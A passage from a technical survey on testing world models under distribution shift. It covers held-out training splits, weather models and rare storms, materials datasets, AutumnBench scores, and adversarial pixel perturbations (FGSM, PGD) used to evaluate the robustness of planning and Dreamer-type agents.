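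The benchmark also shows how hard it is to change only one factor. Cloth Move changes both the size of the cloth and its starting layout. For Push Cube, the main text describes the shift as a new number of cubes, but the appendix describes it as cubes near the edges of the table, with a harder variant that has four or more cubes. The descriptions of Push Sand are inconsistent in a similar way. Without a list of the exact values in each test set, a reader cannot tell which change caused the result.

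On Push Rope, the choice of metric matters as much as the choice of shift. The test rope is only 11% longer than the longest training rope. Structural similarity barely falls because most of the image is unchanged background, as on Push-T, but error in the moving regions rises almost fivefold. Xue and colleagues saw the predicted rope drift from the true one in later frames and come out slightly too straight.

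In Push Cube, the moving-region error falls by about a third under shift, most likely because the shifted scenes contain motion that is easier to predict. An unfamiliar test set can therefore also be easier. A weakness of the metric may contribute. Xue and colleagues noticed that cubes sometimes vanish from the predicted videos under shift, which hardly affects the moving-region error if the real cube stays still. The ordinary pixel error, which captures these disappearances, rose slightly.

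A variant of Cloth Move is a clearer case. When the two arms could move independently, the ordinary pixel error fell from 12.861 on the familiar set to 6.922 on the shifted one. When both arms shared a single motion, it rose from 10.667 to 23.820. Xue and colleagues conclude that more detailed actions help the model to generalise. But independent arms also produce different videos, and the error nearly halved under shift, which suggests that these test videos were easy.

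### Separating shift from difficulty

Performance can fall under shift because the conditions are unfamiliar to the model or because they are harder for any model. A reference model trained on the shifted conditions can separate these causes. Let $f$ be the model under test, trained on the distribution $P$, and let $g$ be a model of the same design, trained on the same amount of data from the shifted distribution $P'$. Writing $E_P(f)$ for the average error of $f$ on $P$,

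$$E_{P'}(f) - E_P(f) = \underbrace{E_{P'}(f) - E_{P'}(g)}_{\text{cost of unfamiliarity}} + \underbrace{E_{P'}(g) - E_P(f)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

Suppose a model trained on the shifted Push Cube scenes had a moving-region error of 5. The difference in difficulty would be $5 - 11.43 = -6.43$, so the shifted scenes would be much easier. The original model's error of 7.47 would still be 2.47 higher than the newly trained model's, but comparing only 11.43 with 7.47 would not show this gap.

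The reference model should be trained on a similar variety of conditions to the original model. A model trained only on 3.1-metre ropes has less to learn than one trained on all lengths from 2.0 to 2.8 metres, so its low error would make the shifted set look easier than it is. Each shift also requires an extra training run for its reference model.

For planning, a reference that takes less work is to keep the world model and give the planner information about what has changed. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) makes this comparison for DINO-WM on Push-T, under shifts that include rotated and rescaled commands. The success rate was 78% without a shift and 54% with one, but an oracle given the shift reached 73%. Most of the 24-point fall therefore came from the planner lacking this information, and about 5 points remained even when it was provided. On Cube, success fell from 50% to 36%,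 and the oracle recovered 6 or 9 of those 14 points, depending on the version used. A larger share of the loss there may come from the task becoming harder.

An evaluator can also let the planner search in the simulator instead of the world model. If success still falls on the shifted set, the task itself has become harder, for instance because a small dot needs more steps to turn a large block. For video models, a simple check is to score a "prediction" that repeats the first frame. Its error measures how much the scene changes, so a lower error on the shifted set would suggest that those videos contain less motion.

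### Pretrained features and changes of shape

Nazirjonov and colleagues used the Push-T values listed earlier to compare three world models with the same planner. LeWorldModel summarises each image in a single vector. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder and keeps a separate description of each patch of the image. Their own object-centric model, SlotContrast-WM, groups features from a newer frozen network, DINOv3, into a few "slots", ideally one for each object. They tested 50 goals and averaged the results over three random seeds.

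When the colours of objects changed, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. Changing the canvas colour hurt all three models, LeWorldModel the most. In a second environment, where a robot arm moves a cube, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM, which use frozen features, stayed close to their ordinary success rates under every shift. When the background colour or the camera angle changed, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to barely above the 48% that random actions achieve. Random actions succeed that often because the success rule ignores where the arm ends up.

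Nazirjonov and colleagues plausibly attribute the robustness mainly to the shared pretrained features. A red block is new to DINO-WM's predictor but hardly new to its pretrained encoder, whereas LeWorldModel's encoder was trained only on grey blocks, so the same test is a larger shift for LeWorldModel. However, the study does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because LeWorldModel also differs from the other models in compressing the whole image into one vector. A stricter comparison would train one architecture twice, with and without pretrained features. Maes and colleagues also report success rates per factor for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, but their two models start from very different baselines.

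Every model failed when the shapes changed. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to altered contact dynamics, meaning that the same push now moves the block differently. *AdaJEPA* (2026), which also tests unfamiliar blocks on Push-T, describes its new shapes as having the same contact dynamics as the old ones. The two descriptions are compatible because the rules for collisions and friction stay the same, but their result depends on the block's outline.

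The failure is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because if every training block is a T, nothing in the data shows how motion depends on shape. *AdaJEPA* and *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* use a fairer design. They train on four shapes (T, L, Z and a plus sign) and test on three others (I, a small T and a square), so the training data contain at least some evidence about the effect of shape. A test of generalisation across any factor that affects motion is more informative if the training data include several values of that factor.

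### From error under shift to claims about physics

Xue and colleagues infer from the large errors on the robot arm and the cloth that their models rely heavily on visual patterns and have not fully learned the underlying physics. They may be right, but the errors alone are weak evidence. The shifts differ in size, with the range of actions growing by 33% for the robot arm and only 16% for Reacher. Part of the arm's error also came from how the network received its actions. When Xue and colleagues gave the actions their own attention layers, the ordinary pixel error under shift fell from 6.559 to 4.596 with the same training data.

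The disappearing sand and water are better evidence. Under shift, the predicted sand pile sometimes shrinks and part of the water sometimes vanishes. Pushing sand across a table never reduces the amount of sand, however much there is, so these predictions are wrong however hard the test set is. Xue and colleagues found these errors by looking at example videos. Counting the visible sand in every predicted video would show how common they are.

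A good result under shift doesn't prove physical understanding either. Reacher's new goals are close to the old ones, so a model could handle them by extending familiar visual patterns. Maes and colleagues cite work in which models accurately fitted the trajectories of physical systems without recovering the laws that produced them.

Physical properties that can't be seen in a single image need particular care. *AdaJEPA* changes physical properties in a maze, and *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* lowers the mass and raises the damping in the same kind of maze. A model given only the first frame would predict the wrong motion even if it understood physics perfectly, so its failure doesn't show whether it has learned physics. The test becomes meaningful once the model can observe a few steps of the new motion and use them. *AdaJEPA* goes further and updates part of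 the model each time the planner makes a new plan.

A more direct test uses the symmetry of Push-T, which shows a square canvas from above, with no gravity pulling in any direction. If the evaluator turns the whole scene and every action by 90 degrees, the physics and difficulty stay the same. The images can still be unfamiliar, because by default the goal marker always has the same position and angle. A fall in success after the turn would show that the model's predictions depend on particular directions on the canvas. An unchanged success rate would support only the claim that the model treats all four orientations alike, and its behaviour with new shapes and weights would remain untested.

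## Holding out combinations, rare events and whole tasks

An evaluator can also create an OOD split by removing one kind of case from the training data, training the model on the rest, and testing it on cases of that kind. For Push-T, this could mean deleting every episode in which the dot hits the T at high speed. This method works even for recorded data, such as weather records, which nobody can regenerate under different settings. It takes more compute than changing the test scenes, because each removal requires a new training run.

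### New combinations and values outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on simple two-dimensional simulations and tested them on familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar objects, and values outside the training range. The models started from random weights so that earlier training on other videos could not influence the results. Only the network that compresses the images was pretrained, and it stayed fixed.

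For the range test, they simulated a ball moving at constant velocity, two balls colliding, and a ball falling after a horizontal throw. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to infer the velocities, and generates the rest of the 32-frame video. Kang and colleagues located each ball from its coloured pixels and calculated the velocity error

$$e = \frac{1}{N\,|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t - \hat v^i_t\right|,$$

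where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v$ is the true velocity and $\hat v$ is the velocity in the generated video. With 3 million videos of constant motion, a model of 310 million parameters had an error of 0.012 within the training range. The true videos themselves score 0.010 because of small measurement errors, so the model was close to perfect. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427.

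More data did not reliably reduce that error. A 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 outside the range after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively. Increasing the model's size to 456 million parameters did not help either.

The combination test used scenes in which several objects fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten combinations for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. Even the set of six includes every pair of object types, so the training videos show any two types interacting, but the model is tested on groups of four that it was not trained on. Human raters marked the generated videos that looked physically implausible. The table gives the results for the largest model.

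| Training combinations | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A test on familiar combinations would have ranked the three models equally. Even on the new combinations, structural similarity barely separated them, rising only from 0.943 to 0.951. Model size also mattered. With 60 combinations, the 90-million-parameter model produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

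Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the volume of data. The table alone can't establish this, because the number of videos grew along with the number of combinations. Training on 600,000 videos in every case would have separated the two effects.

### Evidence that the models copy the nearest training case

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then gave the models opening frames of balls moving at speeds in between. The generated balls sped up or slowed down towards one of the training ranges, although a ball in this simulation never changes speed. With the total number of videos unchanged, most predictions were correct when the gap was narrower, and filling in part of the gap also helped.

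Collisions gave a similar result in two dimensions. Kang and colleagues removed square patches from the grid of starting velocities for the two balls. Errors stayed low in patches surrounded by training data and were large in patches beyond its outer edge.

Kang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models imitate particular training videos. They trained one model only on fast balls moving from left to right, and another on the same videos plus mirrored copies. Given opening frames of a slow ball moving right, the second model sometimes made the ball reverse direction. The researchers suggest that the mirrored videos were the closest match for the slow ball, but the original videos were closer in velocity. The training speeds ran from 2.5 to 4.0, so a ball moving right at 1.0 is 1.5 away from the nearest rightward case and 3.5 away from the nearest leftward one. If the model does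 copy a nearest case, its measure of nearness differs from the physical one, and an evaluator cannot work it out from the simulator's settings.

The clearest evidence comes from a model trained on red balls and blue squares, then given opening frames of a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the object changed to the shape paired with its colour in training. Similar tests with other pairs of properties found that colour was most likely to stay the same, followed by size, velocity and shape. Objects kept their shape in every training video, so a model that had learned this rule would have passed.

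The models could still recombine some events. In one training set, some videos showed a square moving beside a stationary ball, and others showed a ball bouncing off a wall beside a stationary square. A model trained on these videos correctly predicted scenes in which both objects moved.

These results are from 2024 and cover small models and very simple scenes. Physical errors remained common in later studies of large commercial and open models. In *Physion-Eval*, Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to examine videos of physical processes from five leading models. The experts found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) paired identical-looking robot scenes with different text descriptions of a physical property. Across 439 clips from four models, videos that looked plausible often did not match the stated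 property. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that go along with physics but do not enforce physical laws.

Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, found behaviour closer to copying. They collected 1,487 real clips of accidents and mistakes, such as a running child who starts to stumble, and cut each clip when the accident became unavoidable. Without further guidance, the models tended to continue with a routine action and no accident. They came closer to the recorded accidents when given text descriptions that another AI system had inferred from the opening frames. The drift towards routine resembles the drift towards familiar speeds in the earlier simulations, but nobody can check which videos the models were imitating without the training data. None of these later studies repeated the scaling experiment, so the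 finding that scale does not help outside the range applies only to small models trained on narrow data.

### Removing the strongest storms from a weather model's training data

A global weather model is also a world model, though one without actions. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The rarest weather events are often the most important to predict. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, which predicts the weather in six-hour steps, and a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Low pressure at sea level indicates a strong tropical cyclone, so they used pressure to choose which data to remove.

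| Training set | Removed data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| No strong storms | All times with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data | Far too weak |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no strong storms | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Times with pressure below 988 hPa in that region | Some skill in that region |
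| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Times with pressure below 988 hPa in that region | Some skill in that region |

The threshold removes storms of roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. FourCastNet is partly trained to predict two steps ahead, so Sun and colleagues also deleted the two time steps before each strong storm. Otherwise, the storm would have remained in the training data as a prediction target.

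They trained five models on each set from different random seeds, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full or randomly reduced data reached Category 5 strength. The models trained without strong tropical storms predicted a moderate storm. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Underpredicting a storm's strength is the most dangerous kind of error for a warning system, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

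Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong storms matched the others on average error for the whole globe and for the tropics, on weaker storms, and on the paths of strong storms.

Training on strong storms in one ocean did help the models forecast them in another. Models trained without one region's strong storms still predicted intensification there, and their forecasts for many storms reached Category 5 strength. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the models trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as those trained on all the data. The team drew the same conclusion about transfer between regions from Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, according to a university press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026).

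All the training sets still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but learning did not transfer from these to tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different physics. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive the others, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

A simpler test would train one model on all the available data and then wait for rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer models in roughly this way on 178 cyclones. One model, FGN, predicted storm positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds. These results can help a forecaster choose between systems, but they don't show whether FGN can extrapolate, because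 its training data may contain similar storms from earlier years. If a model fails such a test, the evaluator also can't tell whether the model lacked examples or the storm was hard to predict.

The models trained with random removal separate these explanations, as a reference model does in a simulator test. They face the same storms and trained on the same amount of data as the models without strong storms, so extra error in the latter points to the missing examples. The random seeds show how much of the difference could be chance. The regional removals have no such control. Strong storms in the western Pacific account for about 51% of the data that the global removal deleted, and those in the North Atlantic for about 9%. Some of the remaining gap between the regional-removal models and the full models may therefore come from having fewer strong storms of any kind.

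The experiment covers one model design and one kind of extreme event. Each of the 25 training runs took about seven days on four GPUs, which is a serious obstacle for larger models. Sun and colleagues expect similar results for other weather models that learn in the same way, but they describe this as speculation.

When the historical record has too few extreme cases, an evaluator can try to generate some. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model predicted a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. The course of such a storm is itself a model's prediction, so it should agree with an independent physical simulation before anyone uses it as the correct answer.

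### Exploring one environment and taking a test in another

A learner can also face a new environment and a new task at the same time. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a procedure for this called WorldTest. The learner first explores an environment without any reward or goal, and can reset it as often as it likes. It knows what type of test will follow but not the details. The evaluator then derives a test from the environment:

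$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the original environment, $\xi$ contains the hidden details of the test, $\mathcal{M}'$ is the altered environment, $R$ is the scoring rule and $H$ is the number of steps. The score depends only on what the learner does in $\mathcal{M}'$, so people and very different kinds of AI can take the same test.

AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, which include simple games and simulations of processes such as plant growth. Each world has three tests, making 129 in total. In masked-frame prediction, the learner watches a sequence with part of the picture hidden and chooses the correct final content from six options. In change detection, one of the environment's rules changes partway through, and the learner has to report when. In planning, the learner has to make part of the grid match a given arrangement.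 Planning keeps the same rules except for removing the reset button, so only change detection tests the learner on a change in the environment's behavior.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and several language models. The models read each grid as text and had one attempt per problem. The human baseline scored 90.2% overall.

| Learner | Overall | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
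|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random actions or guesses | – | 16.7% | – | 39.9% |

The newest model in the table dates from early 2026, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Random actions reached the goal in the planning problems more often than every model except Opus 4.6. This comparison is rough, because the random agent had up to 1,000 steps and the models could give up sooner, but it shows that many of the problems require little knowledge of the environment.

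The human baseline for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, so a pass-or-fail problem counts as fully solved even if only five of them solved it. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure to represent an engaged person, because some online participants made little effort. The gap between humans and models is probably real, but its size depends partly on comparing a good human result with a single attempt by a model.

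A low score does not prove that a learner has a poor world model. Warrier and colleagues gave an agent the true program behind each environment, and it still scored well below the human baseline on all three kinds of test. The agent searched for plans at most ten steps ahead. A learner that knows the rules can still score badly if it cannot plan far enough or draw conclusions from partly hidden scenes.

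Poor exploration may explain some of the failures. During the first phase, people triggered an average of 92.5% of the rules in an environment, compared with 69% to 83% for the five models in the original study. For four of those models, higher coverage was associated with a significantly higher score. People also used resets to repeat their actions with a small variation, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. On a subset of 24 problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% depending on the prompt's wording.

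### Checking whether a split is really out of distribution

Removing cases from the training data may leave very similar ones behind, as it did with the storms in other oceans. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined how often this happens in materials science, where models predict properties such as the energy needed to form a crystal. They ran more than 700 tests, each of which left out a group of materials, such as everything that contains magnesium. Most of these tests were easy. In 85% of the tests that left out a single element, a leading neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in the results. A much simpler model did so in 68% of them.

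Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "out of distribution". A test set is statistically OOD if some property, such as the elements present, has a different distribution from the training data. It is representationally OOD if the test cases also lie outside the region that the training data cover in the model's own description of its inputs. To check the second condition, they reduced each description to a point on a two-dimensional map and estimated how densely the training data cover the area around a test case $x$:

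$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the position of $x$ on the map, the $x_i$ are the $n$ training cases, and $K_h$ is a bell-shaped function that gives more weight to nearby points. A test case counts as outside the coverage if its density is below a fixed threshold.

| Materials left out of training | Share of test cases outside the coverage |
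|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 7% |
| Five or more different elements | 8% |
| Magnesium | 24% |
| Hydrogen | 87% |
| Oxygen | 87% |

Other researchers had described large models' success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability. According to the table, 92% of those test cases were within the coverage of the training data, so the result was mostly interpolation. But for oxygen, predictions for cases outside that coverage were almost useless.

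Adding training examples reduced errors for the materials with five or more elements, but for hydrogen, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million examples raised the error fivefold. The hydrogen result fits the constant-motion experiment, where more videos from the same range did not reliably help outside it. If a test score improves steadily as more of the same training data is added, the test split probably lies within what that data already covers.

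An evaluator can adapt the check to Push-T by encoding the images and measuring the distance from each test image to its nearest training image. The evaluator then divides the median of these distances by the same median for held-out ordinary episodes. A ratio near 1 suggests that the split is no further from the training data than an ordinary test. The ordinary episodes must come from different recordings than the training data, because neighbouring frames of one recording are almost identical and would make the distances too small.

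The choice of encoder can spoil this measurement. If LeWorldModel's encoder represented a square block the same way as a T, a test with square blocks would look familiar even though the model could not predict how they move. It is safer to repeat the check with an unrelated encoder and, in a simulator, with the true factor values. Even a good density estimate predicts errors only loosely. Li and colleagues found larger errors on average in sparse regions, but individual cases varied widely.

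Checking whether a test event is out-of-distribution requires comparing variables such as wind and pressure jointly, over the whole training set. By pressure alone, the strongest tropical cyclones would count as in-distribution for every version of FourCastNet, because storms outside the tropics had equally low pressure, but the versions trained without strong tropical storms failed on them. The versions trained without strong Atlantic storms could handle a Category 5 storm in the Atlantic, even though it was unprecedented in their Atlantic data, because they had trained on similar Pacific storms.

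Another common check is whether a test case falls between training cases or beyond all of them. It worked for the colliding balls but not for the ball with constant velocity, because the speeds left out of training lay between two training ranges that were too far apart. The check is also of little use for raw images. A case is beyond the training data if it is more extreme than every training case in even one direction, and images have thousands of pixels, so almost every new image meets this condition.

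### Models with undisclosed training data

All these checks require access to the training data. Developers of many large video models have not disclosed which web videos they used for training, so no outsider can certify that a test scene is new to those models. Recent benchmarks reflect this limit. *LabInstruct* (2026), which tests whether video models can show laboratory procedures, does not claim to be free of material the models had already seen. Peddi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" only for events that depart from everyday routine, and do not claim that such events are absent from the training data.

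Testing a model on data created after its release partly guards against overlap with its training data. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of robot videos, includes clips generated after the release of every judge it tests, so those exact clips could not have been in the training data. But the clips were generated from instructions and opening images in public datasets, which a judge might recognise. For models that run on a company's servers, the evaluator also has to record the exact version, since a later version may have trained on the test.

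Test scenes can also come from a simulator. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about video, generates its scenes with a program, partly to avoid material from the web. Warrier and colleagues keep some AutumnBench problems private for a similar reason. Both methods keep the exact test out of a model's training data, but that data may still contain thousands of similar scenes.

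When the training data is unknown for only part of a model, an evaluator can still claim that a split is new to the rest. For example, an evaluator can show that a Push-T split is new to DINO-WM's predictor, even if its pretrained encoder was trained on similar images.

Not knowing what a model was trained on weakens the evidence from its successes more than the evidence from its failures. Having seen a test before usually raises a model's score, so a model that fails on clips it may have seen would probably have done no better on new ones. The drift towards routine actions that Peddi and colleagues observed is therefore still evidence of a weakness, even if some of their clips were in the training data. If a model had continued the same clips correctly, that would have shown that it can handle unusual events, but not that it can handle events it has never seen.

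## Building adversarial test sets by perturbing what the model sees

The most common kind of adversarial split consists of ordinary images whose pixels have been changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The scene and the correct prediction stay the same, so any extra error comes from the pixel changes.

### Two ways to search for a harmful change

Let $x$ be the clean image and $\delta$ the change. The attacker looks for

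$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le B} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta).$$

The attack objective $\mathcal{L}$ increases with the harm the attacker wants to cause, such as the error in the predicted next state. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $B$ is the perturbation budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4.

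The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the objective. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once, moving every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + B\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

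$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_B\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x^k)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_B$ moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

A toy predictor with two pixels shows the difference. It predicts the next horizontal position of a dot as

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 10x_1x_2 - 4x_1 - 5.2x_2 + 2.6.$$

Both pixels start at 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The attacker wants to push the predicted position as far right as possible. At the clean image, the gradient is $(1, -0.2)$, so FGSM raises the first pixel and lowers the second. PGD takes steps of 0.05.

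| Stage | Pixel values | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.535 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.64 |
| PGD, step 4 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.68 |

Lowering the second pixel helps only at the start. Once the first pixel has risen, raising the second helps more, and PGD can switch to raising it. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would report a shift of 0.02, although the worst case in this direction is 0.18.

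Some objectives measure the distance from the model's clean output. Their gradient is zero at the clean image, so a search that starts there may not move. Starting from a random point within the budget avoids this.

Tiny changes can do a lot of harm because their effects add up across an image's many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.001 or −0.001. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM shifts this output by about 2.4, because every change pushes it in the same direction. Random noise within the same budget typically shifts it by less than 0.004, because most of the changes cancel out. An evaluator should therefore always run random noise as a control, but a model that withstands noise may still be easy to attack.

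### Moving the goal in LeWorldModel

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, used PGD to mislead LeWorldModel on Push-T. They first drew the goal scene again with the block 17 pixels away from its true goal and encoded this false scene as $z^*$. They then searched for a small change to the real goal image that brings its encoding close to $z^*$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le B} \big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z^*\big\|^2.$$

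The search took 100 steps from a random start, plus 20 steps that kept every colour value a whole number. The model, the planner and the camera images stayed the same.

| Goal image given to the planner | Success rate over 300 episodes |
|---|---|
| Clean | 87.0% |
| Random noise, budget 8/255 | 87.7% |
| Attack, budget 4/255 | 32.3% |
| Attack, budget 8/255 | 21.3% |
| Clean picture of the false goal | 18.3% |

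In the last row, the planner receives the false goal openly. The attack comes close to that row's figure, so a stronger search for the same false goal could add little. At the larger budget, the block ended nearer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes, so the attack redirected the planner rather than just disrupting it. Altering the camera images instead of the goal image worked about as well, with 35.3% success at 4/255.

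On Cube, the same kind of attack moved the encoding almost all the way to its target, yet success fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%. The cube started within tolerance of its goal in 73% of episodes, so a planner with the wrong goal could still pass. A small drop in success can therefore come from an easy task rather than a robust encoder. Bhosikar and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring how far the encoding moved.

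They also found that a rendering mismatch could cause a large drop in success without any attack. For Reacher, their program drew the checkered floor slightly shifted compared with the training images. Replacing a goal image with a new rendering of the same scene cut success from 56% to below 30%. An evaluator who renders false scenes should first render the true one and confirm that the score doesn't change.

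### One altered frame in a model with memory

Dreamer-type agents carry information from one frame to the next in a recurrent state. The new state depends on the old state, the last action and the new image:

$$s_t = F\big(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \mathcal{E}(o_t)\big).$$

Three other parts of the agent read this state. The actor chooses the next action from it, the critic estimates the value, and the dynamics model predicts the states that follow. One altered frame can therefore disturb all three, and some of the disturbance stays in memory after the image is clean again. For a small change $\delta$ to frame $k$, the later state changes by roughly

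$$\Delta s_t \approx A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\, G_k\, \delta,$$

where $G_k$ describes how strongly the state at time $k$ depends on its image, and each $A_j$ describes how strongly state $j$ depends on the state before it. If every $A_j$ halves the disturbance, about 3% of it remains after five frames. If none of them shrinks it, the disturbance persists. The factor $L$ plays the same part in the growth of rollout errors. In a small recurrent network with random weights, Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, found that one altered frame caused 2.26 times the error of a memoryless network after one step, but only 2% as much after five.

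Damage can last through the scene as well as through memory, because a wrong action changes the scene. If an altered frame makes a balancing agent drop its pole, every later frame will correctly show a fallen pole.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed attacks for agents that use world models. One needs access only to the part of the agent that processes images. Another uses an objective that spans several frames, so that a change to one frame also influences later decisions. The study covered only two agents, an early recurrent world model and the original Dreamer.

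### Five targets inside the agent

A larger benchmark from the same team, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), attacks four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks. Ten tasks come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm presses buttons or slides plates, and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), which includes balancing and walking. The four agents (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) share a recurrent design and differ mainly in how training shapes their internal states. The attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to each agent's weights, and use either FGSM or ten steps of PGD.

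Each agent gets a score that combines its results at several budgets. Let $R(B)$ be the agent's performance under attack with budget $B$, and let $B_0 = 0 < B_1 < \dots < B_K$ be the budgets tested. The normalised area under the curve is

$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{C\,(B_K - B_0)} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{R(B_k) + R(B_{k+1})}{2}\,(B_{k+1} - B_k),$$

where $C$ is the top of the benchmark's scale, 1 for MetaWorld and 1,000 for DMC. If an agent succeeds 100%, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time at budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, its score is 0.48. An agent that always succeeds would score 1.

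The five attacks differ only in their objective. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the agent with the highest average on both benchmarks. The last column shows in how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each attack did the most damage.

| Attack | What the search tries to increase | MetaWorld | DMC | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence | Difference between the action probabilities for the clean and altered images | 0.587 | 0.351 | 12 |
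| Policy entropy | Randomness of the chosen action | 0.468 | 0.381 | 28 |
| Value suppression | How far the critic's estimate falls | 0.497 | 0.350 | 32 |
| Latent drift | Distance between the clean and altered states | 0.597 | 0.391 | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | Mismatch between the state inferred from the image and the state predicted from memory | 0.651 | 0.421 | 4 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 0.873 | 0.819 | – |

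Either value suppression or policy entropy was the most damaging attack in three quarters of the cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test needs several objectives. The table supports this, since an evaluator who attacked only the action probabilities would have missed the most damaging attack in 68 of the 80 cases.

Their further suggestion that value suppression does harm by corrupting the critic is doubtful. In a Dreamer-type agent, the critic helps train the actor, but only the actor chooses actions after training. An attack on the critic's estimate can therefore lower the reward only by also disturbing the state that the actor reads. The result shows that the critic's gradient helps an attacker find harmful changes, but it doesn't show that the fault lies in the critic.

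Although Zhang and colleagues call the score clean-normalised, $C$ is the same for every agent, so an agent that performs worse on clean images tends to score lower however robust it is. Under the dynamics-consistency attack on DMC, Dreamer leads Dreamer-InfoNCE by 0.020, but dividing each score by the agent's own clean performance reduces the lead to 0.003. The published averages also include random noise, and excluding it lowers R2-Dreamer's average from 0.612 to 0.560 on MetaWorld and from 0.452 to 0.379 on DMC. Each score averages the FGSM and PGD results, whereas a worst-case measure would use only the more damaging of the two.

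### How long and how often the attack lasts

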